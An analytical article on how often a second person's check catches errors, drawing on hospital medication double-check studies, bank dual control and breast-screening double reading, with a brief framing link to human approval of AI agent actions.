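# How often second-person verification catches errors, and what this implies for human review of AI agents

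## What a second check is and how its success is measured

In a second check, a person verifies another party's work before it takes effect. Hospitals require one for many dangerous drugs, and banks require one for payments, because a second person may catch a mistake that the first missed. Published figures for how many mistakes a second person stops vary widely, partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

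*Independent Double Checks*, a 2019 article by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit, describes a typical hospital case. A pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose of a chemotherapy drug, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then checks the order, recalculates the dose and compares the result with the syringe. In a bank, one employee enters the payee, account number and amount of a payment, and the bank sends the money only after a second employee has compared those details with the invoice and approved them. Banks call this rule dual control, the four-eyes principle or maker-checker.

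An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending payments. Many agents pause at a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. That person is a checker, like the nurse and the second bank employee.

### Kinds of double-check

The term "double-check" is imprecise. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) discusses a review of 13 hospital studies and notes that only three specified whether the double-checks were independent. In an independent double-check, two people each verify the work before learning the other's answer. In a primed double-check, the checker is told what to expect. For example, a nurse holds up a syringe, says that it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to confirm. ISMP considers such a request ineffective because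 the person asking has already supplied the answer. In a blinded check, the checker does not see the first person's verdict but may see everything else in the file.

Pfeiffer and colleagues sort the work by mental task. They define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag, and a double-check as the same comparison made twice. By that definition, a nurse can double-check a drug alone by comparing it with the prescription twice, whereas a second check always needs another person. They separate comparison from calculation, which produces new information, and from what they call a plausibility review, in which a professional uses her own knowledge to judge whether an order makes sense. For example, a nurse might realise during a plausibility review that a drug needs a different carrier solution, which she could not have learned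 by comparing the label with the prescription.

How independent a second check can be depends on the task. Two people can count pills or calculate a dose separately, write down their results and only then compare them. But anyone comparing a label with a prescription has to read one of them first, which creates an expectation about the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues would therefore drop the term "primed" and instead describe how each procedure limits the effect of expectation. They are right about comparison, but the term is still useful for the avoidable case in which a colleague announces the answer.

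### From error to correction

A second check catches an error only if every step succeeds. The error must be visible to the checker, who must notice it, judge it to be an error and report it, and then somebody must correct it.

Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) retells an anonymous, unverified account from an online nursing forum, which illustrates the first step. A nurse had to inject the diuretic Lasix into a patient's vein and two units of insulin under the skin. The two vials were the same size, and she drew each drug into the syringe meant for the other. The hospital required a second nurse to sign for insulin. The second nurse checked the patient, the label on the insulin vial, the order, the blood sugar and the dose, found everything correct, and signed. None of these checks could have shown her what was in the syringes. The first nurse injected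 a whole vial of insulin into the vein, and the patient recovered in intensive care.

In another case, a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's interferon dose as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist also calculated 0.068 mL, but missed the error when comparing that result with the screen, misreading 0.68 as 0.068. David U (2003) reprinted this case in *Double-Checking* from an ISMP bulletin, which attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

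Judging is separate from noticing, since a nurse may read a dose correctly and not know that it is too large for a patient of that weight. Whether a checker speaks up depends on rank as well as knowledge. The trade magazine Drug Topics described nurses who suspect that a physician's order is wrong but stay silent, in workplaces where people do not question authority. Even when someone voices a suspicion, the other person may easily talk them out of it, which ISMP lists among the common failures.

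Because the steps follow one another, their success rates multiply. If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time when the previous one had succeeded, the check would catch about 77% of errors. If the error is invisible, as in the insulin case, the check's success rate is zero regardless of the other four steps.

### What the second person is for

Reasons to involve a second person include catching mistakes, deterring fraud, and recording who is responsible. Dual control can deter fraud because an employee who wants to pay himself needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. A check can serve one of these purposes without serving another. For example, a signature may establish exactly who approved a dose even if the signer barely looked at it. ISMP reports that many practitioners see the main purpose of independent double-checks as sharing responsibility for safe medication use.

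Lean Blog retells a forum discussion in which one nurse said that a colleague who witnesses the disposal of a leftover narcotic watches until the last drop is in the bin. He wished somebody would watch as closely when he gives a drug to a patient. Lean Blog attributes the difference to the legal problem that a missing controlled substance creates for the hospital. This is only one person's remark, but it fits a general difficulty in judging second checks by what they catch. A rule that deterred every thief would never catch one, so a count of catches would make it look useless. The measures below suit honest mistakes much better than fraud.

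### Detection rate, yield and what remains

A hypothetical pharmacy fills 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of them wrongly. Its rules require a second check on every prescription, but the staff skip it for 100. The 900 prescriptions they check contain 45 of the errors, and the checkers find 36 of those.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Errors caught, as a share of the errors present at the check | 36 of 45, or 80% |
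| Yield | Errors found per item checked | 36 of 900, or 4% |
| Adherence | Checks done, as a share of the checks that the rule requires | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Remaining error rate | Errors that get through, as a share of all items | 14 of 1,000, or 1.4% |

Of the 14 errors that got through, the checkers overlooked nine. The other five were in prescriptions that nobody checked, so more careful checkers would not have caught them.

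Adherence also depends on what the rule means by a check. In *Double checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues observed 3,563 drug administrations that required a double-check. Nurses did a primed check in 92.5% of cases and an independent check in 1.0%. Counting signatures would therefore show excellent adherence, even though nurses almost never checked independently.

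None of the four measures isolates the contribution of the second person, since the first might have found many of the errors alone. Added detection does this. It is the share of errors missed by a single check that a second check then catches:

Added detection = (pair rate − single rate) ÷ (1 − single rate)

If one person catches 60% of errors and a pair catches 80%, the second person catches half of the 40% that the first would have missed: (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. A rise from 90% to 95% also gives 0.50, because the second person again catches half of the remaining errors. When a study compares people working alone with other people working in pairs, the formula gives a net effect. If the first person is less careful because a colleague will check afterwards, the pair catches fewer errors, and the result can even be negative.

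Yield is the measure people most often misinterpret. *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (Pharmacy Times, 2003) describes a study in which community pharmacists randomly checked 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting pickup and found errors in 4.2% of them, or about 240. This figure is a yield because its denominator is prescriptions, and it can't be used to tell how many errors the pharmacists missed. They would have found the same 4.2% if they caught 95% of the errors, in which case about 252 prescriptions contained errors and they missed about 13, or if they caught half, in which case about 480 contained errors and they missed 240.

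In its 2019 table of studies, ISMP correctly gives this result as an error rate per 5,700 prescriptions. But the same table also says that the checks identified "4.2% of errors not detected prior to dispensing", which, read literally, would be a very low detection rate.

Pharmacy Times also cites a second study, which found discrepancies in 2.6% of 15,600 prescription forms and computer labels. The difference between 4.2% and 2.6% may reflect fewer errors or less observant checkers, and the rates alone don't show which. Even a good checker would rarely find a mistake where people make few errors, yet according to ISMP, ward staff who rarely find one doubt that checking is worth the trouble.

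### Counting errors that nobody noticed

Calculating a detection rate requires a count of all the errors present, including those that everyone missed. Researchers have approached this count in three main ways. *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors* (James, Barlow and colleagues, 2009) reviews 60 papers on pharmacies and compares the three.

One way to measure a second check's success is to put known errors, called seeded errors, into a batch of medicines, ask participants to check the batch and record what they find, and compare their records with the list of errors. Only this method gives the exact number of errors there were to catch. James and colleagues caution that artificial errors may not represent the range that occurs in practice and that working conditions in a simulation may differ from real ones. The method may also overstate how well checkers would do at work, because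 participants who know they are in a test may look harder than usual, and because it can leave out the step of speaking up. Writing an error on a form is easier than telling a senior colleague that he has made one.

In direct observation, a researcher watches staff in the real setting or rechecks their finished work, so the results don't depend on staff admitting their mistakes. But people behave differently when observed (the Hawthorne effect), and researchers disagree about how soon this wears off. James and colleagues cite one estimate of one to three hours, while another author suspected that it takes longer. Observers also miss errors, and James and colleagues found that none of the observational studies in their review had validated the observer's accuracy. An error that both the checker and the observer miss is not counted, which makes the detection rate look higher than it is.

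Hospitals already collect incident reports, so using them takes little extra work, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to write down. James and colleagues describe a comparison in which observers found 16 errors among 3,337 prescription orders, while the incident reports for the same orders contained none. The comparison covered a single mail-service pharmacy over five days, so the exact ratio means little.

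But larger counts also suggest that methods of counting errors differ a great deal in what they pick up. James and colleagues cite an estimate by Britain's National Patient Safety Agency of 134,341 dispensing errors a year in the community pharmacies of England and Wales. Community and hospital pharmacies there dispense about 900 million medicines a year, which implies roughly one error in several thousand. *Using Risk Models to Improve Safety with Dispensing High-Alert Medications* (Cohen, Smetzer and colleagues, 2024) cites four well-designed studies of community pharmacies, in which the lowest error rate was 1.7%, or about one in 60. The two rates differ roughly a hundredfold, though some of that gap may come from differences between pharmacies and in definitions of error.

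Under-reporting also weakens comparisons between one checker and two. David U cites an Australian study in which the number of reported medication errors was similar whether one person or two checked the drugs. The actual number of errors may also have been similar, or two-person checking may have prevented some errors while adding a second person who could report the rest.

Cohen and colleagues, who modelled pharmacy errors in 2007 and 2008, regarded any data from reporting systems as suspect. They also said that most practitioners have no real figures for intermediate failures in their own work, such as missed checks. Their team of six pharmacists and three technicians therefore estimated the rates. They took one in 10,000 as the lowest error rate a person could achieve in ideal conditions, often started at one in 1,000 to allow for a single handicap such as time pressure, and adjusted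 from there. Such estimates can help a pharmacy rank its risks, but they don't measure how often checks succeed.

### Where the figure of 95% comes from

The best-known figure in this field is that a second person catches about 95% of mistakes. The March 2003 ISMP bulletin that David U reprinted stated it as a finding about people who check others' work, and cited two pharmacy sources. One was a journal article by Campbell and Facchinetti (1998) on using control charts, which plot error rates over time, to monitor dispensing and checking errors. The other was a 2001 technical report by the psychologist Anthony Grasha and colleagues, from a Cincinnati research laboratory.

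ISMP's 2019 table attributes to Campbell and Facchinetti the finding that an independent double-check detects 95% of errors, "leading to a reduction in the error rate from 5% to 0 ...". The 2003 bulletin uses the same two error rates in a worked example, in which a pharmacy makes errors in 5% of prescriptions, checkers miss 5% of those errors, and 0.25% of prescriptions therefore reach the patient with an error. The example may have taken its numbers from the study, or it may later have been mistaken for a study result.

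Grasha's team planted artificial errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders and measured how many an independent double-check found. ISMP reports that the checks found 95% of the errors and that neither workload nor time on shift affected this rate. Pharmacy Times reports rates of 93% to 97% for studies of this design. These are true detection rates, since the researchers knew how many errors they had planted. They apply mainly to comparing finished medicines with orders.

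*Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (Pharmacy Times, 2002), an earlier overview of Grasha's research, instead applies the 95% figure to pharmacists who periodically checked their own work, with each further check finding 95% of the errors that the previous one had missed. That would be closer to added detection than to a detection rate, and it involves no second person. The overview also reports that pharmacists detected fewer mistakes the longer they had worked continuously on one activity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that time on shift made no difference. It reports that self-monitoring reduced errors by 21% overall. Errors would have fallen much further if pharmacists had checked all their work thoroughly, so the periodic checks presumably covered only part of it.

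The 95% figure is thus reasonable for pharmacists who look for planted errors in finished orders, but it has little support as a general detection rate for second checks. Detection rates in ISMP's own table range from 15% to 100%, depending on the error and the procedure. ISMP's wording changed from "about 95%" in 2003 to "up to 95%" in 2019, but the 2019 article still uses the full 95% in its calculations.

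The error rate after a check is the original error rate multiplied by the share of errors the check misses. If the original rate is 10%, a check that catches 95% of errors leaves 10% × 0.05 = 0.5%, or five errors in 1,000 doses instead of 100. The same table also gives a detection rate of 33% for nurses who double-checked a wrong dose in a simulation. At that rate, the check leaves 10% × 0.67 = 6.7%, or 67 errors in 1,000 doses, more than thirteen times as many as with the 95% check.

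Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) gives both kinds of number in the same passage. It repeats the calculation that an independent double-check cuts an error rate of 5% to one in 400, and it puts the reduction suggested by the literature at about 30%. A 30% reduction would lower an error rate of 10% to 7%, close to the result for the wrong doses. ISMP does not recommend independent double-checks for every high-alert drug, and Patient Safety Solutions (2024) noted that both ISMP and its Canadian counterpart were by then stressing limited use.

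The multiplication is valid as long as the detection rate comes from the same kind of errors, checked in the same way. It becomes unreliable when someone borrows the rate from elsewhere, or squares one person's miss rate on the assumption that two people fail independently. A pharmacy where most errors are wrong-bottle picks and a ward where most errors are dose miscalculations could have equally careful checkers but very different remaining error rates.

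## How often a second nurse catches a medication error

A second nurse's check at the bedside is usually the last chance to stop a medication error before it reaches the patient. In three simulations, pairs of nurses caught more errors than nurses working alone, but a large study of real hospital wards found no clear benefit from mandatory checks. Researchers and safety organisations disagree about whether hospitals should keep them.

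### What the reviews found

*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviews 16 relevant articles found by searching six databases for work published up to October 2010. Only three contained measurements, and most of the others reported interviews, focus groups or questionnaires. In one of the three, a hospital pharmacy's dispensing errors fell from 9.8 to 6 per year after it introduced double-checking, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to support or refute double-checking.

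Koyama, Maddox and colleagues repeated the review in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), with studies published up to October 2018. They found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three recorded only how often nurses followed the checking rules, and another was a simulation. In the third, observers in a Finnish hospital watched nurses give 1,058 doses, 81% of them double-checked. The odds of an error (doses with an error divided by doses without) were 0.44 times as high for double-checked doses as for the others, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.27 to 0.72. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

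Both reviews include a large trial from 1992, in which three geriatric wards in Australia recorded errors for 46 weeks. One ward double-checked its drugs and then switched to single checks, another did the reverse, and the third double-checked throughout. Over 129,234 oral, inhaled and topical doses, the wards recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 with single checks and 2.12 with double-checks, which is 29% fewer. But the researchers counted some kinds of error only when somebody filed an incident report. Koyama and colleagues cite research that finds errors in 200 to 250 of every 1,000 doses. Even if the geriatric wards gave simpler drugs and defined errors more narrowly, they probably recorded only a small share of their errors, and double-checking may not have reduced the unrecorded ones to the same degree.

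A later American trial of insulin injections has a worse problem, because it counted errors differently in its two groups. On the wards that double-checked, nurses reported their own errors anonymously, while on the other wards researchers looked for errors in the patients' records. People report fewer errors than a search of the records finds, so the method favoured double-checking. Even so, the apparent benefit shrank once the researchers allowed for the same nurses giving many of the 5,238 injections. The odds ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.85, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.21, which includes no effect.

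Koyama and colleagues also found that adherence ranged from 52% to 97% of doses in the studies of adult patients. Adherence can be high overall but low at an important step. Observers watched nurses give 2,000 doses in a British children's hospital and recorded adherence of at least 90% for 11 of the 15 steps in the procedure, but only 30% for the dose calculation, which two people can easily do independently.

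### Seeded errors in simulations

The simulation that Koyama's team rated as good is *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018). In it, 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated adult patient with sepsis. The researchers randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 to give the sedative midazolam, which needed only a single check. They planted two errors, a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

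All the double-checking pairs caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs. Only seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) and two of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%) caught the dose error. By the formula for added detection, double-checking caught all the vial errors that a single check would have missed, but only 27% of the dose errors that a single check would have missed. The label on a wrong vial contradicts the order, so a nurse who reads both carefully can see the mistake. To catch the wrong dose, she presumably had to redo the calculation or know what dose to expect.

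These percentages come from very few nurses. For the dose error, the odds ratio for detection was 5.0, with an interval from 0.90 to 27.74, so the data are compatible with no difference. For the wrong vial, it was 19.9, with an interval from 1.0 to 408.5. Counts of 11 out of 11 and 7 out of 13 reproduce the vial figures, which suggests that only about half of the pairs were included in that comparison. Even if double-checking pairs caught only 76% of wrong vials, all 11 of 11 pairs would catch the error about one time in 20.

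The design also doesn't separate the effect of the check from the effect of the drug. Nurses know insulin is dangerous and may handle it more carefully than midazolam whatever the policy says, which would make the double-check look better than it was. Four of the 22 single-checking pairs chose to double-check anyway, which would make the double-check look worse than it was. In some double-checking pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along. The first nurse might have caught those errors if she had been alone.

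A smaller simulation in a British children's hospital avoided the problem of different drugs by having nurses work both alone and in pairs. The scenarios had built-in prescribing errors and unsuitable drugs. The 21 nurses caught 49 of 76 problems (64%) alone and 37 of 42 (88%) in pairs. The second nurse therefore caught about two thirds of what a single nurse would have missed, the best result in any of the simulations apart from the wrong vial.

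### Mandatory checks on working wards

Johanna Westbrook, one of Koyama's co-authors, directs a patient-safety research centre at Macquarie University. She led the observational study that found that almost none of the checks required by hospital policy were independent. Over 22 weeks in 2016, seven trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each drug, its dose and how the nurses checked it, without seeing the medication charts. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared these records with the charts. The reviewer counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules as an error, except for wrong timing.

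Of the 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required an independent double-check, nearly all got a primed one instead, and 231 got an incomplete check or none. The policy explicitly prohibited nurses from sharing details of the drug before or during the check, and a flow chart showed what each nurse should do.

Mandatory double-checks made no visible difference to the error rate. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21. The potential severity of the errors was also similar. But the comparison group had only 231 doses, and the data fit anything from a 35% fall in the odds of an error to a 21% rise, so a useful effect is still possible. The detection rate can't be calculated from these data, because the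 reviewer judged the dose that the child received and so didn't count errors that the nurses had already corrected.

For another 1,577 doses the double-check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The reviewer found 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 37 per 100 of the rest (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from wrong doses, at 17.3 per 100 with a double-check and 29.0 without. Again, almost none of these double-checks were independent.

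An observational study cannot establish that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones don't, because the nurses decided which doses to check. Suppose that nurses skip a mandatory check mainly on easy doses, where they make 10 errors per 100, and carry it out on hard doses, where they would make 20 without it. If the check halves the errors on the hard doses, both groups have 10 errors per 100, and the check appears to have no effect. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics, but they did not measure how difficult a nurse thought a particular dose was.

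The same problem could make the optional checks look better than they were. Nurses were more likely to ask for an optional check when they were not multitasking. A nurse with time to find a colleague may also have time to measure the drug carefully, so her dose might have been right without the check. Westbrook and colleagues suggest instead that nurses recognise when they need help, which also fits the data. They note that nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often.

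### A randomised trial of independent checks

Westbrook's group ran a randomised simulation trial of independent double-checking and released the results in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses to a session. They gave sets of drugs containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes double-checking independently. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the drug sets, so the nurses could not save the second check for doses that worried them.

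Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error. They caught 77.7% with independent double-checks (interval 72.9% to 81.9%) and 66.3% with single checks (60.9% to 71.4%). The added detection was therefore:

(0.777 − 0.663) ÷ (1 − 0.663) = 0.34

The second nurse caught about a third of the errors that a single check would have missed. A nurse working alone caught two thirds of all errors. If the second nurse had caught the same share of those missed errors, the pair would have caught about 89% of all errors.

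The effect of double-checking differed much by experience. Nurses with at least five years in the job caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with double-checks. Early-career nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with double-checks, but this drop may be due to chance, since the adjusted ratio between the two rates was 0.98, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.11. The trial therefore found no benefit for early-career nurses, but did not establish that double-checking made them worse.

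The researchers tested for social loafing by comparing how many errors nurses caught alone and as the first checker of a pair. Early-career nurses caught 26.0% more errors alone than as first checker. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), a hospital trade press article, reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure must refer to the first checker, because pairs caught more errors than nurses working alone. Among experienced nurses, the second checker more than made up for any lost effort by the first, but this was not true among early-career nurses.

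| Simulation | Seeded errors | Single check | Double-check | Added detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues | Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Douglass and colleagues | Wrong dose for weight | 9% | 33% | 27% |
| British children's hospital | Prescribing errors and unsuitable drugs | 64% | 88% | 66% |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | Mixed | 66.3% | 77.7% | 34% |
| 2026 trial, experienced | Mixed | 63.2% | 82.5% | 52% |
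| 2026 trial, early-career | Mixed | 73.0% | 67.0% | −22% |

The second check added a similar share in the 2026 trial (34%) and for the wrong dose in Douglass's simulation (27%). However, pairs detected 77.7% of errors in the trial, while pairs in the simulation detected the wrong dose only 33% of the time. Most of that gap was already present in the single checks, so a high detection rate may reflect how easy the errors are to see more than the value of a second person. No result for mixed errors reached the 95% that pharmacists achieved with finished orders.

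The trial is the best evidence so far on what independent double-checks can achieve, but it doesn't show what nurses would achieve with them on a ward. Westbrook reports that the participants overwhelmingly considered independent double-checks unworkable on a busy ward, which fits her observers' rarely having seen one in Sydney. A hospital that orders independent double-checks may therefore get primed ones, for which the ward study found no clear benefit.

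### What a double-check costs

In the Sydney ward study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double-check, with an average of 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs and 5.5 minutes for others. This adds up to 107 hours per 1,000 double-checked doses, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and 69% of them required a double-check, so second nurses spent roughly 133 hours a day on checking. The researchers estimated the cost at about 2.7 million Australian dollars (1.5 million US dollars) a year.

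In 2026, Westbrook put the figures higher, at about 300 hours a day and 4.5 million Australian dollars a year for a children's hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses a day. She also cites an estimate of five million dollars a day for all Australian hospitals, which extrapolates well beyond the wards that anyone has timed. The time involved varies with the setting. An earlier study of a geriatric ward estimated that single-checking would save only 17 hours per 1,000 doses, about a sixth of the Sydney figure. In the 2026 trial, independent double-checking added about five minutes per set of drugs.

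Finding a second nurse also takes time. *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2024) describes an American pediatric intensive care unit where the computer locked its screen until a second nurse signed. The search took 2 to 32 minutes, with an average of 7.5. Meanwhile, the patient went without the drug and the first nurse could not use the computer for anything else.

Whether the time is well spent depends mostly on how often the first nurse would miss a serious error. At the Sydney hospital's hourly rate, 6.4 minutes cost about 5.90 Australian dollars. Suppose the second nurse catches a third of what the first misses, as in the 2026 trial. If the first nurse would miss a serious error in one dose out of 100, each serious error the second nurse catches costs about 1,800 dollars. If the first nurse would miss one in 10,000, the cost is about 177,000 dollars. This estimate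 makes ordinary ward practice look better than it is, because it combines the cost of a mostly primed check with the added detection of an independent one. Even so, the same check might be worth its cost for one drug but not for another.

### The dispute over mandatory checks

ISMP defended selective double-checking in June 2019, two months before Koyama's review appeared. That September it replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreeing that most of the studies were poor but arguing that this gave hospitals no reason to abandon the practice. Six of the 13 studies had measured only adherence, so they could not show whether checks worked. Few had looked at double-checks reserved for the most dangerous drugs, which is the policy ISMP recommends.

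ISMP's reasoning is sound on this point. Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether double-checking reduces errors, yet in their conclusions they also wrote of "generally an absence of effectiveness". Their data support only the first, weaker claim.

ISMP overstated the case for double-checks when it wrote that all seven studies comparing them with single checks had found fewer errors with double-checks. In one of the studies, a hospital reported four errors in seven months of double-checking and five in seven months of single-checking. Another, in 12 rural American hospitals, found that 9 of 10 errors reached the patient with double-checks and 16 of 23 with single checks, which if anything favours the single check. The seven also include the insulin trial, which counted errors in two ways. Because several of these studies share the same kinds of flaw, their agreement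 is weak evidence.

Koyama and colleagues counted Douglass's simulation as showing no significant association, while ISMP counted it as a success for double-checking. Pairs caught both the dose error and the wrong vial more often than nurses working alone, but the confidence interval for the dose error included no effect, and the interval for the wrong vial just reached it.

Koyama and colleagues also reasoned that only 1% to 4% of administration errors injure a patient, so even a large drop in errors might prevent few injuries. ISMP replied that this average covers all drugs, but it wants double-checks for those most likely to cause a catastrophe. The reply is sound, but nobody has measured whether double-checks prevent such catastrophes, which are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of doses to detect a difference.

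The 2026 trial supports ISMP's belief that independent double-checks can catch more errors than single checks. It also supports the Macquarie researchers' doubts about a universal rule, since early-career nurses gained nothing and independent checks take time that ward staff say they lack. The two positions are closer in practice than the argument suggests, because ISMP opposes double-checking every high-alert drug and Westbrook wants nurses to remain free to ask for a second check when they think they need one.

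People still disagree about whether a rule or the nurse should decide when a second check is needed. A nurse knows things about the patient and the shift that a list of drugs can't include. But a nurse who has misread a dose and feels sure of it has no reason to ask for help, and a rule would require a colleague to check anyway. That is a good reason to keep the rule for the few drugs with which a single slip can kill, provided the check is independent, but a weak reason to keep the long lists that many hospitals now use.

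### Hospital policy since 2024

The American intensive care unit with the locking computers had run four projects to improve adherence to double-checking, but medication errors did not fall. It then dropped the requirement. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland, Miller and colleagues, 2024) covers 37,968 doses of high-risk drugs given to 4,417 children over 40 months. Reported medication errors, length of stay and deaths did not differ between double-checking and single-checking. A double-check took 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.94. The share of nurses who favoured single checks rose from 59% to 94%.

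The result is encouraging for hospitals that want to drop the rule, but the error count came from staff reports, which miss most errors. Patient Safety Solutions adds that computers now do most dose calculations and barcode scanners compare the drug with the order, so the second nurse may have had few errors left to catch. A hospital without that equipment could get a different result. The unit's nurses could also still ask a colleague to check when they had a question.

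In late 2023, English hospitals still normally had long lists of mandatory checks. Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, requested the policies of England's acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run its general hospitals, at that time. All 82 usable policies required a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, 78% for all children's medicines and 77% for drugs given into a vein. Although 63% required the check to be independent, only 26% included an explanation of how to do this or why it mattered. Of 48 medication safety officers who answered a survey, 4% thought practice always followed the policy, and the most common answer was "some of the time" (33%).

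Halligan and colleagues suspect that such lists grow because hospitals add a drug after each mistake without testing whether the check would have helped. They also mention that nurses feel reassured when a colleague has looked at the dose, a benefit that error counts leave out. Nurses may therefore resist removing the check even if errors don't rise.

Public funders in Australia and England are now paying researchers to help hospitals remove routine double-checks. The Australian government's medical research fund has granted five million Australian dollars to the Safe-Check programme, which will replace double-checking with a more structured single check in 10 hospitals that treat children. Macquarie University estimates in *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* that this could free more than 500,000 nursing hours a year. The university also says that double-checking does not improve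 error detection, but that claim is too strong given its own researchers' 2026 trial. ISMP's Canadian counterpart, which warned in 2024 that requiring too many double-checks may cause "checking fatigue", is a partner in the programme.

The English programme goes further by testing the change before hospitals adopt it widely. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned 12-month feasibility study in six clinical services at three hospital trusts. These services will make a single check the default and remove the second signature from their electronic systems. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can use a "supported" single check, in which they prepare and check the drug themselves but discuss any difficulty, such as a complex calculation, with a colleague. Cancer wards are excluded because they have their own procedures. Observers will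 record errors before and after the change, so the count will not depend on incident reports alone.

Other researchers want to improve double-checks rather than remove them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms or had no colleague free to help. They recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff and space to do them independently. Reminders, training and barcode audits raised adherence in some studies, but higher adherence does not necessarily mean fewer errors, as the American unit's four projects showed.

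The feasibility study in England prepares for a larger trial that could compare the two policies directly. Halligan (2025) describes it as a cluster waitlist trial, in which some groups of wards switch to single checks while others, which switch later, serve as the comparison. The trial will test whether reducing double-checks saves money without increasing harm to patients.

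## How much a second reader adds in breast cancer screening

Studies of nurses' double-checks are either small simulations or ward studies that can't count the errors the nurses caught. Breast cancer screening provides much more data. In most European programmes, two specialists look at every woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and the programme records both verdicts. Many of the cancers that both specialists miss later cause symptoms. An interval cancer is one found after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. In large English and Dutch studies, the second reader increased the number of cancers found by 10% to 13%. The effect on false alarms depends on how a programme settles disagreements.

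Screening researchers use "cancer detection rate" for a yield, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. They call the share of cancers that screening detects "sensitivity", and estimate it by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) cites British figures of 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening and 2.9 per 1,000 found between rounds, which implies a sensitivity of about 75%.

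Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses. Some grew after the screening, so the readers could not have seen them. But a slow-growing cancer that both readers missed may be found only at the next round, or never. Britain screens women every three years and the Netherlands every two, so new tumours have more time to appear between screenings in Britain. Sensitivities from different countries are therefore not directly comparable.

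### Double reading and arbitration

Readers in England are radiologists, specially trained radiographers or breast clinicians, and each must read at least 5,000 cases a year. A reader examines a batch of mammograms from about 40 women in 20 to 30 minutes and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. A second reader then examines the same batch. If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a group makes the final decision.

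The second reader can correct the first by spotting a missed cancer or by opposing an unnecessary recall. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) compares the decisions of both readers at 33 English centres. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison in the southern Netherlands, where the programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman either reader wanted to recall.

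| | England, with arbitration | Southern Netherlands, without arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 |
| Cancers the first reader found | 6,428 | 616 |
| Further cancers only the second reader found | 627 | 82 |
| Recalls the first reader wanted | 38,295 | 2,928 |
| Final recalls | 32,863 | 3,540 |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 10% in England and 13% in the Netherlands. In the Netherlands, the second reader also added 612 recalls, of which 530 were false alarms, or between six and seven for each extra cancer. In England, at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19% of women, but arbitration reduced the share recalled to 4.08%, below the 4.76% that the first reader alone would have recalled.

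Arbitration can also dismiss cancers that a reader noticed. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings in Norway, after which 911 women were diagnosed with interval cancer (cancer found between routine screenings). For 117 of these women (13%), at least one reader had seen something suspicious, but a consensus meeting had dismissed it. Some of the 117 may have had new tumours unrelated to the original suspicion. The English comparison doesn't count cancers missed this way, because women cleared by arbitration have no further tests.

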